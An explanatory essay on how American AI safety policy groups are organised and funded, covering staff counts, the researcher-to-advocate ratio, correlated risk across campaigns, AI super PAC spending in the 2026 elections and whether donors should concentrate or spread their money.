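A funder who can't tell which campaign will succeed can back a portfolio of several. This protects the funder only if the campaigns would fail for different reasons, but many AI policy campaigns depend on the same donors, politicians and arguments.

### Who does what

American groups specialise partly because of tax law. A charity, called a 501(c)(3) after a section of the tax code, can do research and a little lobbying but must stay out of elections. A 501(c)(4) group can lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no tax deduction for their gifts. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, as long as it does not give them money or plan its spending with them.

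The staff figures in the table are outside estimates from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), so some are out of date. The lobbying and grant figures come from *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, an essay for donors.

| Main work | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Policy research | Centre for the Governance of AI | About 40 staff |
| Research on corporate power | AI Now Institute | About 15 staff |
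| Lobbying Congress | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $310,000 spent on lobbying in 2025 |
| Lobbying and advertising | Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | One $3 million grant in 2024 |
| State bills | Encode | About 7 staff |
| Briefing legislators | ControlAI | About 10 staff |
| Protest and public campaigns | PauseAI | About 20 staff |
| Elections | Public First | About $15 million on one race |

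Litigation is missing from the table because few groups specialise in it. The challenge to OpenAI's restructuring came from a loose collection of charities, former employees and Elon Musk.

Many people who work on AI policy have other priorities and would not call their subject AI safety. AI Now focuses mainly on the power that a few companies hold over workers and the public. Labour unions lobby about automation and surveillance at work, and child safety campaigners lobby about what chatbots say to teenagers. Humans First Action, a conservative populist group, held town halls in ten cities across six states to oppose what it calls a handful of billionaire tech executives. These groups can still work with safety groups on audits or against preemption.

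### Counting the field

McAleese estimated that about 500 people worked full time on non-technical AI safety in September 2025, up from 100 in 2022, and that another 600 did technical research. McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on AI safety. An employee of one Cambridge centre, listed with 25 people, replied that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks.

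The published list has 45 organisations and 489 people. That includes 85 people at government bodies, such as the EU's AI Office, and 20 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so more than a fifth of the total do not work for independent groups. The list leaves out unions, child safety groups, Public Citizen and even ARI. The organisations that McAleese classed as advocacy groups have a total of 79 staff.

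Jason Green-Lowe made a separate count for the United States in 2025, using websites and LinkedIn profiles. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He left out government employees, most professors and people who worked on recruitment or fundraising. He also left out the ten staff of his own group, CAIP, because it was about to close. Counting all ten as advocates would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1.

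Some researchers also meet officials. Green-Lowe assumed that they spent a tenth of their time doing this and were half as effective as professionals, which lowered the ratio to roughly 2.8. He did not publish his list of groups, partly because some prefer not to attract attention, but he said he would consider sharing it with people who had a specific concern about his method. The published figures do not show how he classified a think tank that both writes papers and briefs Congress, or whether he included any unions. Adding groups that mostly campaign could change the ratio a lot.

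The field is small by both counts. At CAIP's cost of about $1.6 million a year for ten people, 500 people would cost $80 million a year, about as much as AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional elections.

### Are there too many researchers?

Green-Lowe thought the ratio was backwards. He compared advocates to carpenters and researchers to surveyors. One surveyor can help a thousand carpenters place their houses well, but adding a fifth surveyor does almost nothing for a lone carpenter. He argued that AI policy research has an effect only if someone takes it to decision-makers, so a field with fewer than 60 advocates could not use the work of 200 researchers. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie proposes one to three advocates per researcher.

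The comparison works well for papers that never mention a particular law, but less well for research that officials request. California's working group had no lobbyists, but its report helped SB 53 become law. METR's measurements reach legislators through newspapers. Advocacy is therefore one of several ways a finding can influence a decision, and the right ratio of advocates to researchers depends on what the researchers study. The case for moving people into advocacy is strongest for researchers whose work nobody in government has requested or read.

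### When spreading bets helps

Suppose a funder backs ten campaigns, each with a 5% chance of success. If their results are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. But if all ten depend on the same event, such as one senator's decision, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of any success is only 5%.

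Most real portfolios fall somewhere in between. Suppose every campaign needs the same policy window, which has a 25% chance of opening, and each campaign has a 20% chance of succeeding if it opens. Each campaign still has a 5% chance overall (0.25 × 0.20), but the chance that at least one succeeds is 22%.

| How ten campaigns with a 5% chance each are related | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
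|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 0.5 |
| All need the same policy window | 22% | 0.5 |
| Two independent groups of five, each succeeding or failing as a whole | 10% | 0.5 |
| All succeed or fail together | 5% | 0.5 |

The average number of successes is the same in every row. Spreading effort makes both total failure and total success less likely. That is worthwhile if one strong law would remove most of the danger, but not if a law helps only when several others pass too.

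American AI safety campaigns share at least three dependencies, one of which is the Democratic Party. Democrats sponsored the state safety laws in California and New York, and the party's victory in November has improved the prospects of most federal proposals at once, just as a defeat would have hurt them all. Even after that victory, no bill can get 60 votes in the Senate without Republicans.

They also share funders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest in the field and has made large grants to ARI. The Future of Life Institute is an exception because it received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, according to *ai policy 501 c 4 recommendations for individual donors*. CAIP had no such gift and closed after its grants stopped. Anthropic and its employees are also important funders, so a fall in the company's value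 or reputation could hurt many groups in the same year.

Third, groups can depend on the same message. If they all warn of one danger and it is slow to appear, officials may stop listening to all of them. Leicht thought this had begun to happen after early warnings about biological weapons. Officials would still listen to groups that talk about jobs, national security or children, though those groups might ask for something different from what the other groups want.

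### The race in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, the co-sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 23, 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Spending by two networks of super PACs made the race the most expensive fight over AI that year.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its largest donors.

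Leading the Future attacked Bores first. It said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. Bores warned that the attack would frighten other legislators away from the subject. The publicity made him nationally known, and groups partly funded by Anthropic then came to his defence. By mid-June they had spent more than $10 million, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged another $3.5 million, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). In the end, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

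Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026), who had also campaigned on AI safety. So Leading the Future defeated its target without electing an opponent of regulation, and Public First lost with almost twice as much money. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He did better than forecasters had expected, but one race is not enough to tell whether Public First's advertisements helped him or Leading the Future's made voters sympathetic to him.

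The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, of which $21.3 million, or 42%, went on the Bores race, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). It summarises *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election records for The Intercept. Public First's share of the Bores spending would have paid for CAIP for about nine years.

Counterspending is the political money that opponents spend in response to a group's own. When each side responds to the other, the race becomes more expensive and much of the spending cancels out. Leicht adds that an opponent does not have to match the original sum, because once a donation becomes news, a small campaign against the donor can do as much damage as a large one against the candidate.

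Public First could answer that it had to respond, because if nobody had defended Bores, Leading the Future might have gained a reputation for ending the careers of politicians its donors disliked, as Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, already had. On that view, the $15 million was meant to reassure other legislators, so its value doesn't depend on whether Bores won. Leicht reports that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a position on AI. But the attack on Bores cannot have silenced Congress, since members of both parties sponsored AI safety bills that summer and autumn.

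### What the money bought in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, most of it before November (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

Leading the Future spent cautiously after the primaries, putting about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest such expenditure was $4.8 million from Leading the Future's network to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

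*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) covers cryptocurrency and AI super PACs, which together spent $250 million. The candidates they backed won the races that were never in doubt, but most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. A super PAC can therefore advertise a high success rate without having changed any result.

Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, but Republicans did badly in general that year, so their defeats are weak evidence of the effect of AI money. Voters' rejection of data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures is more direct evidence of what people wanted, though many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity and land, not the safety of AI models.

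Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election. In October OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. If the industry's donors agree, they may cut their spending in 2028 or make it less visible. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had already moved more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

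### Many organisations or one

Leicht thinks the safety movement has made itself easy to oppose. In July 2026 he predicted that employees of the leading AI companies would soon become rich as those companies went public, and that many would want to spend the money on AI policy. He expected them to find only a handful of groups in Washington able to use it. The largest groups would get most of the money, build a record with it and attract more, while remaining tied to the strategy they had used to reject the June 2026 draft federal law.

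He wants many separate organisations instead, because politicians need to hear the case from people they can be seen with without political damage. A candidate on the right may be interested in AI safety but not want a donor with roots in the Democratic establishment. A moderate who likes the technology industry may accept narrow rules for the most capable models but avoid the usual pro-regulation groups. A left-wing populist won't meet anybody connected with an AI company. One organisation cannot suit all three, and a bill that needs 60 senators may need all three kinds of politician.

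Separate groups would also be harder to attack. Opponents can raise money against "AI safety" when it means a few organisations with similar staff and donors, but they would struggle to describe a defence hawk, a union and a free-market think tank as one conspiracy. Leicht adds that nobody knows which policy is best, so a movement that unites behind one agenda could win in Congress and still fail to make AI safe.

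His opponents argue that groups gain influence by concentrating their effort. They expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation, and they think no Democrat can win an election against organised labour, child safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. They conclude that safety groups should join the existing coalition, choose the right target and put all their effort into it.

Whether a funder should concentrate or spread its money depends on how much another million dollars would help a campaign that already has plenty. Ten independent campaigns with a 5% chance each have a 40% chance of at least one success. The funder should concentrate if the same money would give one large campaign a 50% chance, but spread if it would give that campaign only a 30% chance.

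Leicht thinks extra money adds little once a group has found a message that works and persuaded its first few politicians, because after that most of it goes into elections, where opponents spend in response. The race in New York supports him, as does Baumgartner and colleagues' study of lobbying, which found that better-funded sides had only a slight advantage. But neither shows that a small group can manage without money. CAIP, which had two lobbyists, was well short of the point where more spending stops helping.

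Leicht's plan would spread risk poorly if employees of the same two or three companies funded all ten organisations, because a scandal at one company, or a fall in its share price, would affect every group. Opponents could also trace the money and claim that the groups only appear to be independent. Leicht replies that real disagreement among the groups would make this charge hard to believe. That requires donors to let experienced political staff choose their own tactics, and he admits that such staff would not defer to donors anyway.

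### Specialists, coalitions and radicals

Other political fields divide the work between groups that advise officials privately and groups that press them in public. Segerie would like AI policy to do the same, because international bodies are reluctant to admit organisations they regard as campaigners. His think tank, CeSIA, once took the page about risks off its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake. Green-Lowe argued that hiding a group's purpose doesn't work, because officials who mistake the group for an ordinary think tank have no reason to call it in an AI emergency, and those who discover its purpose stop trusting it.

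One solution is for a cautious group to invite a blunt speaker, whose views it does not have to endorse. Segerie describes how AI Safety Connect, which organises events alongside international AI summits, had officials listen to a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe above 99%.

Coordination is harder when groups have different funders and principles. Green-Lowe tried to coordinate American advocates and found that sharing their plans did not lead them to adopt a common one. Segerie points to the International Campaign for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons, in which hundreds of organisations made a single demand, for a ban, until governments took it up. The campaign won a Nobel Peace Prize, but the nuclear-armed countries have kept their weapons.

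A joint text can also end up weak. Segerie recalls that about ten organisations, most of which had called for international limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific risk, to avoid putting off officials. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and submitted its own paper. The American letter of September 2026 avoided this problem by setting out a minimum, which left each of its twenty signers free to ask for more. That format suits groups with different funders better than a single detailed bill does.

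Advocates also disagree about whether radical groups help moderate ones. A demand to ban superintelligence may make compulsory audits look like a reasonable compromise, and officials who want to calm protesters may work with a moderate group. But opponents can cite the most extreme demand to discredit everyone who wants regulation.

Britain fits the hopeful account, since Burnham proposed independent checks soon after ControlAI's supporters introduced a bill for a ban. But many other people and events could have influenced him. Radicals probably do more good where politicians can tell the groups apart. In Washington, the groups share donors and often staff, so an offence by one is more likely to count against the others.

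### Why funders avoid lobbying and repetition

In 2025 the research group Redwood Research received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving, and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, received nearly $40 million. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying that year, less than a hundredth of either grant. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* contrasts that $310,000 with the more than $105 million that eleven large technology companies spent on lobbying the federal government. The companies' total covers every subject they lobby on, but even a tenth of it would be over thirty times what the Action Fund spent.

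Tax rules explain part of the pattern. The essay takes the example of a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity. Under the rules in force since 2026, the donor can deduct all but the first $25,000 (0.5% of income), at a rate of 35%. This saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. Gifts to a lobbying group aren't deductible, so for the same cost the group would get only $658,750. Private foundations may give to lobbying groups for some purposes, but they have to supervise the money more closely, so most don't give to them.

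This cannot be the whole explanation. A commenter on the essay pointed out that several charities that do advocacy, including PauseAI's, were also short of money, even though their donors get the full deduction. Reputation matters too. A large funder that pays for a fight with an AI company or a political party may expose its other grantees to attack, while if a research project disappoints, the funder loses only the grant.

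Green-Lowe blamed the funders' backgrounds. He examined the public biographies of grant-makers at the five largest AI safety funders in 2025 and counted the equivalent of 19 people with research experience and five with political advocacy experience. He inferred that the grant-makers preferred the kind of work they understood. He was not a neutral judge, because most of these funders had turned CAIP down. Several also consulted political experts outside their staff. But he was right that someone who has never lobbied will find it hard to tell a good lobbyist from a bad one, especially since lobbyists rarely publish what they do. Open Philanthropy hired a governance specialist in April 2025, shortly after it decided not to fund CAIP.

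Funders also dislike paying for the same thing twice. This makes sense in research, where a second group that proves the same result adds little, but it makes less sense in politics, where officials often act only after several people they trust have told them the same thing. Segerie writes that colleagues often told him an institution was "already covered", and that this sometimes meant one person had given one talk there in 2023.

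He asks funders to stop treating repetition as waste, which goes too far when similar groups are visiting the same friendly offices. A second group adds most when it reaches people the first cannot, such as a conservative group that Republican senators will meet. Funders who choose groups this way also build a better portfolio, because their bets are likely to fail for different reasons.

Staff may be the tightest limit. Leicht says too few experienced political operatives know AI. Yet one British commenter on the donors' essay, with five or six years in lobbying and contacts in government, had seen only one or two suitable jobs in up to a year of looking. Both can be true if small groups lack the secure funding to create senior posts. New organisations also need time to test their messages and earn a reputation before they can spend large sums well. Leicht therefore advises future donors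 to announce what they would support before they sell their shares, so that the groups exist when the new Congress begins work in 2027.
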